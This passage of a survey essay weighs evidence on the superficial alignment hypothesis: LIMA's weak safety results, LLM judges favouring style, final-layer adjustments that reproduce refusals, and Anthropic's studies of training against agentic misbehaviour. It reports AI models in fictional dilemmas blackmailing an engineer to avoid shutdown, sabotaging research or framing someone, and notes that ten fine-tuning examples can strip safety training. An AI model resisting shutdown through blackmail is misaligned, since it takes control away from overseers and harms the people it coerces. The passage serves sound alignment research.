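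LIMA's training set included only 13 toxic or malicious requests, with answers that partly or fully declined and explained why. Zhou and colleagues judged 80% of its answers to 30 sensitive test prompts to be safe. Ten of those prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA answered only six of them safely, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 31% to 83%. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

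A later experiment suggests that LIMA's data can make a model less safe. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a version trained on LIMA's data, using AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. On a scale from 0 (safest) to 1 (least safe), the base model scored 0.66, the LIMA version 0.84, and Meta's own Llama 2-Chat 0. A base model may fail to carry out a harmful request because it is bad at carrying out requests in general. Training on LIMA's examples makes it better at this, and the 13 refusals among them were apparently too few to offset the added risk.

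Chia and colleagues tested alignment separately from problem-solving and writing. They showed each model 221 dialogues and asked it to pick the better of two replies to each, judged mostly on helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Random guessing would score 50%. ChatGPT scored 86.6%, Vicuna-13B 65.9%, the untuned LLaMA-13B 61.8% and Alpaca-13B 49.5%. Vicuna closed about 17% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT, compared with 71% on MT-Bench. With 221 dialogues the margin of error is about six points, so Vicuna's four-point gain over LLaMA may be due to chance.

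Writing was well ahead of alignment. Dolly V2, the chatbot from Databricks, earned about 87% of ChatGPT's grades for relevance and coherence in writing, though score ratios make weak models look better than they are. It scored only 54.2% on the dialogues, which means it could barely tell a good reply from a bad one, and a reader would hardly have guessed this from its memos and poems.

In Chia and colleagues' table, Vicuna scored nine points above LLaMA on helpfulness and two points below it on honesty, although they wrote that fine-tuning had improved its honesty but not its helpfulness. The scores are what one would expect if Vicuna had learned ChatGPT's manner better than its accuracy. The test measures only whether a model recognises a good reply, so a model that does well on it may still give bad replies.

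### Re-testing the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the experiment that LIMA's preference study could not replace. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or as many as a dataset contained. They then scored the models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. The scores followed a power law:

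P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is fitted to the results. If b were 10, doubling the data would multiply the score by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. The curve must eventually level off because no score can exceed 100%, but it had not leveled off at a thousand examples.

The team had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error to find out what the additional examples taught. Formatting had mostly stopped improving after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Zhou and colleagues were therefore right that a model learns a format quickly, but wrong if they meant that its skills are complete by then. Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

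They also argued that fine-tuning can help a model use new facts, but part of their evidence fits the hypothesis well. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. Before they taught the models this news, a version fine-tuned for reasoning answered 32 of the direct questions correctly, and the base model answered 8. The fine-tuning data contained no recent news, so the fine-tuned version must have made better use of what it already knew, or guessed better.

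*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Zhou and colleagues' view. It compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 2: LoRA, which trains small adapters, and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Models with adapters trained on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful answers than models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. Training the adapters on 52 or 326 times as much data made no significant difference to any of the five qualities that GPT-4 Turbo graded.

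The team then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token in the answers at that point. LoRA mainly changed the beginnings of sentences and left the rest much as the base model would have written it. Full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout, and when those models hallucinated, they often repeated wording from similar training examples.

These results do not really conflict with those of Raghavendra and colleagues, who trained their models on the tasks they tested. Ghosh and colleagues mostly used general chat data, and they warned against applying their findings to fine-tuning for particular abilities. Their study also shows that later training can achieve more than it does with 1,000 examples, because Llama 2-Chat outperformed every model they had tuned. They attributed this to Meta's RLHF or to better and larger datasets. They did not evaluate safety, and they dropped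 the last 200 prompts of their benchmark for that reason.

Chen, Perin and colleagues did include safety, and measured how much of alignment is superficial in a fairly literal sense. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Its final layer, W, then converts h into a score for every possible next token. The team froze the base version of Llama 2 and added only an adjustment, ΔW, to that layer, so that the scores became

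(W + ΔW)h

ΔW is an adjustment trained to reproduce Llama 2-Chat's next-token probabilities. It can change which token the model picks, but not how the earlier layers process the text. The results below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Size | Base model | Final layer adjusted | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
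| Harmful requests (lower is better) | 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests (lower is better) | 13B | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| School mathematics | 7B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| School mathematics | 13B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Truthfulness | 7B | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Truthfulness | 13B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The adjustment reproduced all of Llama 2-Chat's improvement in toxicity and safety, but on average only 58% of its improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. One problem asked for the total cost of several dozen pastries. The base model just added up the prices per dozen. The adjusted model worked through the problem in steps, as Llama 2-Chat did, and got the three separate costs right ($204, $160 and $330), but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The adjustment led the model to set out the calculation, which helps, but its addition was still unreliable.

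A model can pass these safety tests by starting its answers differently. Chen and colleagues found that the base model and Llama 2-Chat differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer, and that the adjusted layer removed nearly all of that difference. Because this behaviour is easy to add, it may also be easy to remove. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety training. In their own test, attaching the adjusted layer to such a model restored 88% of the effect. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, so matching ChatGPT's refusals at release is a weaker safeguard for an open model than for a proprietary one.

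Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that supporters and critics had disagreed partly because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They measure how much has to be added to a model for a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, and P_θ is a program that can use the model's weights, θ. C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. The program can contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, so the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can share one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on C.

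The team tested three open models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. At 16 bits per weight, the smallest model takes up about 6 gigabytes, roughly 40,000 times as much.

Models that had only been through pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. Pretraining may supply the ability, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, but a gigabyte of additional information is not superficial in any ordinary sense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how long a "short" program can be, so they offer a way to measure the hypothesis without deciding whether it is true. None of their three tasks tested refusals or honesty.

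### Judges and tests of alignment

LLM judges can almost completely hide the difference between style and skill. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task. GPT-4o then chose between their answers, using the LIMA study's judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy with LIMA's data | Accuracy with task data | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
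|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred a model that was right less than a third as often as the other. The title of *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a paper on how LLM judges fail in alignment benchmarks, fits this result. On the multi-step questions, the judge's preference agreed with accuracy, so judges are not always misled, but a win rate alone does not show whether the preferred model was more accurate.

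A more objective test can mislead too if developers train a model on cases like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic, which had earlier found that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The study used three such dilemmas, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

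The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. It fell to 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. Training on such cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a developer who looked only at the 1% figure would have overestimated how much the training had helped.

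A dataset of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better, though it looked much less like the test. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on them did best in the audit.

The content of the advice strongly affected how often the model misbehaved. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, about 19 times the rate with it. Both versions of the data were conversations in which an assistant gave advice, so the difference is hard to explain if alignment teaches only a format. The result supports LIMA's preference for a few good answers over many mediocre ones, however.

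Other training also carried over. The team trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The stories weren't aimed at blackmail, but the training still cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In the blackmail scenario, the model acted on its own and used tools, and its good behaviour in chat did not carry over. The toxicity and refusal tests of 2023 would not have revealed such a gap in an open model either. The team also warns that its scenarios cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour, and that its methods might not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards during training.

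Models given identical fine-tuning can still adopt different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them the same alignment fine-tuning. The values the models adopted depended on the documents. An open model trained on ChatGPT's answers may therefore refuse the same requests as ChatGPT without sharing its values.

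Gains from training against benchmarks can carry over if there are enough benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%.

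For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The best methods also reduced nearly all of the problems in simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

In a related experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. With just over 2,000 examples, the best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The first result is 90% of the second, the same figure as in Vicuna's headline, but this comparison covers only the failures that the benchmarks measured. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
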